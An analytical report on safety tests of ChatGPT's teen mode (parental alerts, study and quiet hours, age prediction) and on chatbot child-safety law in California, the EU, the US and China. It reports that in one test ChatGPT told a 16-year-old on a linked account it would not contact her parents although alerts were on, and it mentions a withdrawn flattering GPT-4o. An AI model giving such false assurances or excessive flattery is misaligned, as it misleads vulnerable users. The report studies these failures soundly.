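An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, that the company welcomes independent evaluation but does not believe these tests reflect how its safeguards work in practice. OpenAI says its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both sides could be right, because if more teenagers used ChatGPT once school began, the number of hotline displays could rise even as the share of crisis replies with a hotline fell. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing that share.

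Funding is unlikely to explain the poor rating. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute, the part of Common Sense Media that ran the tests, takes funding from makers of the products it evaluates. OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). But Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter chatbot laws, so it isn't disinterested.

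The tests show that a company with control of every layer launched new protections and still missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists thought necessary. They can't show that a better model would have done better, or that a better teen mode couldn't have closed the gap. Finding out would require testing two models, each with and without the same teen mode. OpenAI could do this in a few days, but outsiders can't switch the parts on and off.

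### Why so few alerts arrived

Common Sense Media tested what triggers a parental alert in ChatGPT. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and posed as four invented teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

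Testing over several weeks produced four alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent account got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, a second account sent 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted help, and produced two alerts within an hour of the relevant tests. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, and no more came as the testers kept disclosing crises.

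Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI instead says that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the company said that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. Common Sense Media checked and found that it had linked some of the new accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. OpenAI has since added the delay to its help page.

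The delay would explain why new accounts linked for less than three hours produced no alerts, while accounts in use for weeks did. It would not explain why new accounts linked for longer also produced none. Common Sense Media hasn't said how many of those there were. If there were 12, the true chance of an alert in such a conversation could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, and if there were only 6, it could be as high as 39%. Either would be a low rate for conversations this explicit, but the test is too small to show that alerts never fire on new accounts. Four alerts from two accounts are also too few to establish that account history triggers them.

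Part of the delay is deliberate, because OpenAI has people review each concern about self-harm or disordered eating before sending an alert, which should spare families some false alarms. The process seems to have become faster since November 2025, when alerts took at least 24 hours to arrive, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. One critic quoted there wants to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked in August how many families had linked accounts and how often the system failed to send an alert. By October, OpenAI had published no such data for individual features.

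For now, a parent who links accounts because they are frightened for their child may get no warning for the first few hours, when it could matter most.

### Controls that a teenager can get round

Parents can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. ChatGPT turns this mode on by putting "@study" at the start of each message. When Common Sense Media's testers deleted the prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. When the mode was off, a new reminder suggesting it appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT still did the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch.

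OpenAI told Fried that it intentionally left a way out of Study Hours. It consulted education experts and teenagers, and chose a flexible tool over a parental lock. That is reasonable for a study habit, because a 16-year-old has to learn to study without being forced. The tutoring mode usually guided testers through the work when they let it. But a parent who sees "Study Hours" in a list of parental controls may well expect a lock.

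Quiet Hours shut the app for a period the parent chooses. Testers found no way past them within ChatGPT, but they could get in by changing the device's time zone.

Break reminders are the feature most relevant to a teenager who has come to depend on the chatbot. Testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders appear to depend on the length of a chat rather than time spent in the app, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could talk all evening without getting one. A deployer could easily fix this without changing the model.

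### What has to happen before an alert helps

Even a reliable alert helps only if several things happen. The parent has to know that the controls exist and link the accounts, and the teenager has to stay linked and keep using that account. OpenAI has to detect the crisis and send the alert, and the parent has to see it and respond well. In this invented example, 1,000 teenagers tell a chatbot about a crisis.

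| Step | Share who pass it | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Parent knows about the controls | 60% | 600 |
| Parent links the accounts | 30% | 180 |
| Teenager stays on the linked account | 80% | 144 |
| Alert goes out | 50% | 72 |
| Parent sees it in time and responds well | 70% | 50 |

Together, these rates leave 950 of the 1,000 without help from an alert. In this example, getting families to link accounts would help more than improving the alerts. If OpenAI made its detection perfect, the number helped would rise from 50 to about 101, whereas if every family linked accounts and detection stayed the same, it would rise to 280.

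The same calculation shows that alerts can do little to make up for a weak model. Suppose a weak model fails to direct 1,000 teenagers in crisis to help, while a better model fails to direct 500. If alerts reached 5% of the first group, 950 would still be without help, nearly twice as many as with the better model and no alerts.

Real families would also differ in ways the multiplication doesn't account for. A teenager hiding something has more reason to unlink, so the third rate may be lowest for teenagers in the most danger. Parents who link accounts may also be the most likely to notice a problem even without the link.

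As Torney told the Senate, most parents of teenagers who use AI don't know about it, and parents won't look for controls on an app they don't know their child has. Parents get a notification if a teenager unlinks the accounts, but not if the teenager opens a second account with an adult's date of birth. An alert gives the parent only a brief description of the concern and links to support. Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation, advised OpenAI on alerts about violence. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, calls notifying a parent "a critical first step" and adds that parents need a way to get more context.

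### How many families use the controls

OpenAI has not said how many teenagers have a linked account. Social media companies have offered similar tools for longer, and the known rates of use are low. According to The Hill, Snapchat's chief executive told senators that 200,000 parents had linked to about 400,000 teenagers' accounts, less than 1% of its 60 million users under 18. Social Media Today cites a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

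Those figures are several years old, and use has grown since. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) reports that the number of US teenagers in its supervision programme more than doubled in a year, but it gives no starting figure. Doubling could mean going from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%, which would make a big difference to a law that relied on parents.

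In August 2026, in a trial where US states accuse Meta of designing its apps to hook children, the court saw internal documents on two Instagram tools that teenagers could turn on themselves. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that 1.8% had adopted Take a Break, which suggests pausing after a set time, and 8.7% had adopted Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote when Take a Break launched that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be true, because 90% of the 1.8% who adopted the tool is about 1.6% of teenagers. A regulator who wants to know whether a control protects children should therefore ask what share of all children's accounts use it.

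Mosseri told the court that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). He also said that the early figures were "entirely moot" by late 2024, when Meta turned the feature on by default for teenagers. If he is right, turning it on by default did more than three years of offering it as an option. George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that leadership had declined to make Quiet Mode the default for younger teenagers, and that turning such features on would have noticeably reduced use of the app. A company that earns more when teenagers stay longer has a reason to leave off the tools that shorten their visits.

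ChatGPT's teen mode is on by default, so its content protections don't depend on parents, but its alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. Instagram's alerts about repeated searches for suicide and self-harm, which began in February 2026, likewise go only to parents in its supervision programme (Fortune, 2026). A chatbot company could require every teenager's account to be linked to a parent's, as Common Sense Media suggests for ChatGPT if OpenAI doesn't find another way to help unlinked teenagers. That would close the gap left by optional linking, but it would shut out teenagers whose parents refuse or aren't around to agree.

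### Whether controls reduce harm

Widespread use of parental controls would matter only if the controls helped. Project MYST, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago, surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents in the 2023–24 school year. It found no link between how closely parents monitored their children and how well the children could regulate their attention to social media. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke described the unpublished study to a New Mexico jury, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*. She said teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to limit that time.

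This does not mean that monitoring fails or makes things worse, because parents often step in when there is already a problem. Supervised teenagers could therefore look no better than others even if supervision was helping them. Lembke was also a paid witness for the state in its lawsuit against Meta. To find the effect of a control, researchers would need to offer it to some families at random and follow all of them, which Project MYST did not do. The study does weaken the claim that heavy use results from parents not trying. Because it concerned social media, it offers little evidence on whether an alert in a crisis helps.

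The case for alerts is stronger where someone is ready to act on them. The mental-health apps Sonar and Alongside had staff who phoned the guardian and followed up, whereas ChatGPT's alerts leave any follow-up to the parent. This is evidence that alerts can work as part of a whole service, but it doesn't show that a notification alone is enough.

Teen modes also let teenagers keep using the product, a benefit that tests of failures leave out. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or getting things done in a given week. The figure covers almost any ordinary use and doesn't measure how much they learn. Still, it gives some idea of what teenagers would lose if OpenAI followed Common Sense Media's advice and kept them off ChatGPT until its protections worked.

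Families seem to want shared responsibility. In its response to a UK government consultation, Internet Matters (2026) reports that parents and children accept a role in staying safe online but say they can't do it alone.

### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT puts teenagers who give their true age into its teen mode. OpenAI relies on age prediction to identify those who don't. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers the general topics users discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and how long they have had it. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode can get out by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

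Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode.

OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting what a user says about their age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, it says, users get added content protections that are weaker than those in the teen mode. The test ran for half that time, so the accounts might have switched later. But even by OpenAI's description, a 13-year-old who registers as an adult could go two weeks without the full protections.

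Waiting makes sense for a decision about the whole account, since anyone can type "I'm 13" as a joke, but it makes less sense for a single reply. If a user says she is 13 and then asks about crash diets, the chatbot can immediately answer as it would answer a child. At worst, an adult gets a cautious answer. Training a model to follow such cues well could make up for a weak age check by protecting teenagers the check has missed.

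Published error rates are scarce. *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, by Keegan, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT's age-prediction system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure emerged from a dispute inside OpenAI over whether to let adults use ChatGPT for erotic content. It is unclear whether it covers minors in general or only those who had claimed to be adults, the group for whom age prediction is needed.

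Age detection could misclassify more adults than teenagers, because most people who say they are adults are telling the truth. Suppose 100,000 accounts have adult birth dates, but 5,000 of them belong to teenagers. A system that missed 12% of the teenagers would leave 600 in the adult version and move 4,400 to the teen mode. If it also misjudged 5% of the adults, it would move 4,750 of them, so more than half of the accounts it moved would belong to adults. OpenAI could catch more of the 600 by acting on weaker evidence, but that would restrict more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have already been placed in the teen mode and see the checks needed to leave it as an invasion of privacy.

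If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, it notifies both the teenager and the parent, removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. The parent can't correct the mistake, because OpenAI lets only the teenager verify their age, and a 16-year-old may not want to, since it would mean losing the adult account. Letting the parent who set up the link confirm the teenager's age would prevent this.

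Stricter checks would catch more teenagers but might push some towards worse products. NYU CSMaP points to research on US states that began requiring age checks for pornography, where some users hid their location with VPNs and others went to sites that ignored the law. With chatbots, teenagers could turn to foreign services or run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no deployer would protect them. But teenagers have less reason to leave a chatbot with a teen mode, because it still helps with homework, while the pornography laws shut minors out completely.

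### What teenagers give up in privacy

To guess a user's age, a company has to study how that user behaves. Tech Policy Press describes a dilemma for both Google and OpenAI. Analysing more behaviour comes closer to surveillance, but collecting less can make the estimates less accurate and leave younger teenagers unprotected. The analysis covers adults too. Persona deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. That reduces the risk of a leak for people who verify their age, but OpenAI still analyses everyone else's behaviour.

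Alerts also intrude on a teenager's privacy. Before a parent is notified, a reviewer whom the teenager has never met assesses what may be the most private thing she has ever written. The alerts are vague because they don't show parents the chat itself, which protects a teenager who has asked about her sexuality, for instance, from a parent who would punish her for it. Adding the time of the conversation, as Common Sense Media recommends, would help a parent respond without revealing much more. If alerts included the transcript, some teenagers would probably stop confiding in the chatbot or move to an account that their parents didn't know about.

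Some teenagers are in danger from a parent. OpenAI's reviewers could in principle take that into account, as Sonar's staff can, if the conversation made it clear, but OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether they do.

Other privacy settings are less protective than parents might assume. OpenAI can train its models on teenagers' chats, as it does with adults', unless the teenager or a parent opts out. Memory is also on by default in most places. In Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, a lawyer for the children's advocacy group Fairplay objects that limiting memory requires parental controls, and calls the lack of automatic protection "a major gap in safety". Memory can help a chatbot spot warning signs, but it also stores a record of a teenager's troubles and can make the chatbot feel more like a friend who knows them.

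Teenagers can weigh these drawbacks if they know about them. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old on a linked account that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. A girl who believed that reply could confide in the chatbot because she thought nobody at home would find out. OpenAI could correct this by stating in the model's instructions for linked accounts that parents may be alerted and that it must never promise otherwise.

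## How laws and courts divide the duty

California's newest chatbot law makes the company that offers the chatbot responsible for risk assessments, protective settings and audits. European law also applies to the company that trained the model, and a US judge has let a family pursue a claim against such a company. The table compares the main rules.

| Rules | Who owes the duty | Stage | What has to be shown | Who checks |
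|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Operator | During use | A protocol for suicidal users; yearly counts of crisis referrals | A state office collects reports; injured users can sue |
| Adam's Law, California | Operator | Before release and during use | A risk assessment, protective settings and reasonable measures against harmful replies | Auditors, prosecutors and families |
| EU AI Act, models | Model developer | Training and release | Documentation; for the largest models, safety testing too | The European Commission's AI Office |
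| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company selling the system and organisations using it | Before sale and during use | Risk management, testing and human oversight | Usually the seller first, then national authorities |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | After harm | A defect, an injury and a link between them | Courts |
| AI LEAD Act, a US federal bill | Mainly the developer | After harm | Harm from the product's design or a missing warning | Courts |
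| China's 2025 draft rules | Provider of the service | From design to shutdown | A security assessment | Internet regulators |

### California's first law and a veto

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

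The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a business deploying another company's chatbot can be the operator. Such a business may have to change its contract with the supplier to get the records that SB 243 requires.

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed the stricter AB 1064, which would have judged a chatbot by what it could do, regardless of which layer was at fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his concern that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. Newsom asked instead for a bill that built on SB 243, and the result was a longer list of requirements for operators.

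### What changed before Adam's Law passed

SB 1119 became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* records votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The final text is milder than the June bill in several places.

| Subject | June bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
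| Harmful replies | Measures that "prevent" them | "Reasonable measures" to prevent them |
| Flattery | Validation that serves engagement and impairs a child's choices | Excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Crisis alert | To a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | For an imminent threat of self-harm, to a linked parent as soon as practicable, or a direct route to a crisis line instead |
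| Audit | Every year | Every two years |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages; emotional harm must amount to serious distress |

An intermediate version of the bill also required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors (CalMatters, 2026). The final law dropped this general duty. An operator must still reduce the risks its own assessment identifies, but it has less reason to look for risks nobody has listed. Families can still rely on ordinary negligence and product-liability law, which Adam's Law leaves in place.

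The new definition of flattery is easier to apply because a reviewer can judge from the conversation whether praise is out of proportion, without working out whether the company wanted to keep the child talking.

### Whom the law covers and how it finds children

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. A homework tutor that remembers pupils and chats with them as a character called Max, a relaxed older pupil, might qualify, but one that only explains biology probably would not. An operator that keeps children out must check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but has none of the other new duties.

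Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. For apps, Eichen and Leong expect the age to come mostly from a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, similar to the child flag ITIF wants. Websites without this signal will need another method. Under the state's proposed regulations, facial age estimation or an identity document would be enough, but a typed-in date of birth would not. An operator that skipped age checks would have to limit adults, as well as children, to two hours a day until it knew they were adults.

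Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It removes SB 243's special rules for known minors from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later. During that time, the requirement for three-hourly break reminders for children lapses, though the suicide protocol still applies to all users.

### The assessment before release

Under the final text of SB 1119, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before it offers a new chatbot or an update that materially changes how an existing one works. The text names four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. For each, the operator must summarise the results of any tests. It must also cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, describe any tests of its own, and explain why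 if it used only public benchmarks. It must then take and document reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

The law does not set a minimum number or length of test conversations, or an acceptable failure rate. An operator could arguably satisfy its wording by testing 200 single messages, although Peart and colleagues found some of the worst failures when warning signs were scattered over a long conversation. The operator also keeps the full assessment and publishes only a high-level child safety policy.

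OpenAI would probably have needed a new assessment for the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. Most of OpenAI's test results had looked good, so an accurate summary would have too. Such an assessment is most useful when the operator has already thought of the right test.

A supplier's update could also trigger the duty. If the company that supplies the homework app's model replaces it with a version that behaves quite differently, the app maker may have to assess its tutor again, even though the app maker changed nothing.

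### Settings that work without a parent

A child's account must start with push notifications and memory of earlier conversations switched off. Chats are limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. This avoids the main weakness of optional tools such as Instagram's Take a Break, which few teenagers adopted. Unlike ChatGPT's break reminders, a daily limit would also work on a teenager who keeps opening new chats.

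For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may leave memory on by default if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to high-risk topics. The law does not count information needed for a child's safety as memory, whatever the child's age. A chatbot could therefore keep a note that a 14-year-old had been skipping meals, without building a detailed picture of her life.

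Parents must be able to adjust each default and to block the chatbot for a child under 16. Operators must promote these controls with reminders and tutorials. By 2028, they must also begin testing every two years whether samples of parents and children can find and use the safety features. Operators must show a child with a linked account a notice that a parent may receive alerts. ChatGPT assured a 16-year-old tester that it would not contact her parents, which would contradict that notice.

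The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. An operator that rents its model from a developer can filter out some, such as obscene material, but has fewer ways to prevent others, such as encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law. If an operator negligently left memory on for 100,000 children, the maximum penalty of $5,000 per child would total $500 million. Families can sue over harmful replies, missing default settings or a failed crisis protocol, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Only prosecutors can enforce those last two requirements, which are the part of the law closest to safety by design.

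### What a model supplier owes

Adam's Law places no duty on a company that only supplies the model. The Assembly Committee's analysis says at one point that the bill would require "developers" to act, but the legal text binds operators. This makes no difference for ChatGPT, because OpenAI is both developer and operator. But if the homework app counts as a companion chatbot, its five-person maker, not the model's supplier, has to assess the model's risks and reduce its flattery.

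The law also gives the app maker no right to see the supplier's test results. The app maker can ask for them in the contract, but a small one has little bargaining power. California's SB 53 binds developers of the most powerful models, but it covers catastrophic risks rather than dangerous diet advice.

Placing the duty on operators fits poorly with the principle of the cheapest cost avoider, which assigns liability to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Every operator that rents a model that flatters users has to work around a fault that the developer could correct once. The threat of penalties may lead operators to press developers for better models, but only if operators can tell which models are safer.

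### Who audits the operators

Operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. They also need an audit before releasing a modification that their own assessment finds riskier for children. Smaller operators are exempt from audits until 2032, so the homework company would have to meet the law's main duties for four and a half years before its first audit.

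The law contains two versions of the audit section, and a companion law, AB 1405, determines which one applies. AB 1405 became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If it takes effect by 1 January 2027, as California laws normally do, the lead auditor will not have to certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 instead requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars those with a financial interest that could compromise their independence. It stops auditors from taking a job with the company only while they are working on the audit, whereas an earlier draft would have stopped them for 12 months afterwards.

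Auditors must report whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and describe how the operator tested its safety measures. They can see the operator's documents, but the law does not require them to talk to the chatbot. An auditor could confirm that an operator had a procedure for parental alerts without discovering that the alerts failed to arrive, as happened in some of Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT.

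The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can obtain the full report for cause. The public gets only a high-level summary. That protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests were any good. The June bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final law omits that provision.

### Industry's objections and OpenAI's support

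Five business groups objected to the March version of the bill in the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). They liked the general approach of allowing children to use AI with protections, but pointed out that the bill expected operators to assess data from actual use, which a company cannot have before release. They also warned that prosecutors could seek punitive damages without showing harm, and that each late notice could count as a separate violation.

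The legislature removed all mention of punitive damages and the requirement for data from actual use. It kept the standard of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", which the groups called very hard to apply because children differ so much in resilience. A court should have little difficulty applying it to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but would find it harder to decide when a friendly chatbot has harmed a lonely teenager. Companies cannot easily predict how a jury would decide such a case.

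The groups were also sceptical of audits. They said companies subject to European audit rules had spent millions of dollars on outside fees and had to start a new audit as soon as one ended. Auditing every two years and exempting smaller firms reduces that cost. The groups also said that auditors need clear standards, and that none exist for a platform's effects on children. But they called the bill's detailed assessment criteria too prescriptive, and looser criteria would give auditors even less to check against.

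TechNet, another industry group, argued that fixed time limits make little sense for a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork. A parent can raise the limit, but a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account has no way to raise it.

OpenAI took a different position from these groups. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, the company strongly supported the bill, including assessment before release and independent audits. It defended memory, saying it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. The exceptions for safety information and for older teenagers partly reflect this view. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, welcomed the law's treatment of memory but wanted further study to improve "key provisions".

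Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak with the governor to influence the legislation shortly before it passed. Supporting the bill probably had a downside for OpenAI, which is large enough to face audits that many competitors will avoid until 2032. But ChatGPT for Teens already had several of the features in the bill, and the law places no duties on OpenAI when it rents its models to other companies.

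### Three roles under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation, such as a school, that uses an AI system in its work. The homework app's maker would be the "provider" of an AI system, and the company that trained the app's model would be the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

Since 2 August 2025, model providers have had to document training and testing, publish a summary of the training data, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The homework app's maker therefore has a legal right to some of the information that it would have to bargain for in California. Developers of free and open models are exempt from much of this documentation unless their models pose systemic risks.

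The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to the harms that worry parents, but the code focuses on effects on society as a whole and doesn't clearly require developers to test the diet advice a model gives teenagers.

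For most chatbots, the system provider's main duty is to make sure users know they are talking to AI. This duty has applied since August 2026, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this summer's amendments did not postpone it. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A companion app that pressured a 12-year-old into dangerous behaviour could break this rule, whoever trained its model.

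Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include companionship, but it may cover a school's AI tutor that evaluates pupils and uses the results to steer their learning. The tutor's provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, with attention to under-18s, and in most cases certifies its own compliance. The school must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the amendments moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

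The power to fine model providers took effect in August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did, according to the amended timetable quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material.

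### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a new high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Under a test suggested in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Its duties then cover only the modification.

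Few app makers will come near that threshold. Suppose a supplier trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the homework company fine-tunes it on 5,000 tutoring sessions of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Computing rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the company would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 500,000 times as many as it used.

Computing is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to safety. Under this test, the homework company could undo part of its supplier's safety training without becoming responsible for the model. It would remain responsible for the tutor as a system, but the AI Act would not generally require it to test the tutor again unless the tutor counted as high-risk.

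### Europe's product liability rules

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives injured people a claim for compensation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took care, and covered injuries include medically recognised psychological harm.

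The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated it into the product and it made the product defective. Components can be software or connected digital services, so a rented model could qualify. If the homework app recommended a starvation diet because of the model's training, the family could claim the full amount from either company. The model's supplier could defend itself by showing that the fault came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions, such as the prompt that told Max always to take the user's side. The supplier's contract with the app maker could shift the cost to the app maker afterwards, but could not limit what the family recovers.

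Proving what went wrong inside a model is difficult, and the directive eases that burden. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company that still controls its software cannot escape liability by saying that a later update introduced the fault.

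Two limits could weaken these claims. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the developer of a downloadable model may escape liability, although a company that builds the model into a commercial product does not. The directive's introduction also says that information is not a product. Chatbot makers may argue that a harmful reply is information, like a passage in an e-book. Families would answer that the defect is in the system that produced the reply, and courts will have to decide.

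### The Garcia case and the AI LEAD Act

A US court considered a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the claim that it failed to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to accept the company's free-speech defence at that stage.

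The claim against Google is the most relevant to model suppliers. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had first developed the underlying technology at Google and that Google later helped the company build its product. In US law, a component supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The judge found Garcia's allegations sufficient for the claim to continue.

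At that point the judge had to assume that the facts Garcia alleged were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the model was defective or whether Google was involved enough in the app to be responsible for it. The companies also had an unusually close relationship. A developer that only rents out a model could say that it took no part in designing the app, and a family would then have to show that the model itself was defective.

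The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability rules for AI. Developers would bear most of the liability, and deployers would be liable mainly for misuse and unauthorised changes.

Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o, illustrates how the AI LEAD Act differs from the European directive. Under the directive, a family could claim against the toymaker, FoloToy, for the finished bear and also against OpenAI if the model was defective. Under the AI LEAD Act, much would depend on whether a court saw FoloToy as a developer or as a deployer that had made an unauthorised change. If it was neither, the family would have to pursue OpenAI over a toy that OpenAI did not design. The bill would give developers a strong incentive to check their customers, but deployers that make few changes to a model would have less incentive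 to choose it carefully.

### China's whole-lifecycle approach

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional connections with users. The draft makes providers responsible for safety from design and operation through upgrades to shutdown. They must watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user threatens suicide. Minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Providers must assess security when they launch a service and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

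The draft would also require providers to clean their training data and be able to trace it. The same provisions call for data that reflects "core socialist values", so the power to inspect a model's training can serve political censorship as well as child safety. Like Adam's Law, the draft focuses on the company that offers the service, but it reaches further into training when that company builds its own model.

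### What a checker can verify

These laws rely on four kinds of evidence. Training records, which only the developer has, show which data it removed, what instructions its raters followed and which example conversations it used. The EU's AI Office can request this kind of documentation, while an auditor under Adam's Law can obtain it only if the operator has it. Even complete records do not show how the finished model will behave.

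A test result is closer to what matters, and an outsider can repeat the test if the company provides the same version of the chatbot and enough details of the method. But the result depends on the choice of test. OpenAI's own mental-health tests of GPT-5 produced far better results than Peart and colleagues' tests of a later model, and both sets of results could be accurate. Adam's Law requires operators to explain their methods but lets them choose the tests, so an auditor could certify good results that all came from easy tests.

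Whether controls work is the easiest thing to check. With a few test accounts, an inspector could check in an afternoon whether memory is off for a 14-year-old and whether the app closes after an hour. Common Sense Media found a way around ChatGPT's Study Hours this way. With usage data, the inspector could also check how many families use a control. But a chatbot could pass all these checks and still give a child bad advice in the first ten minutes.

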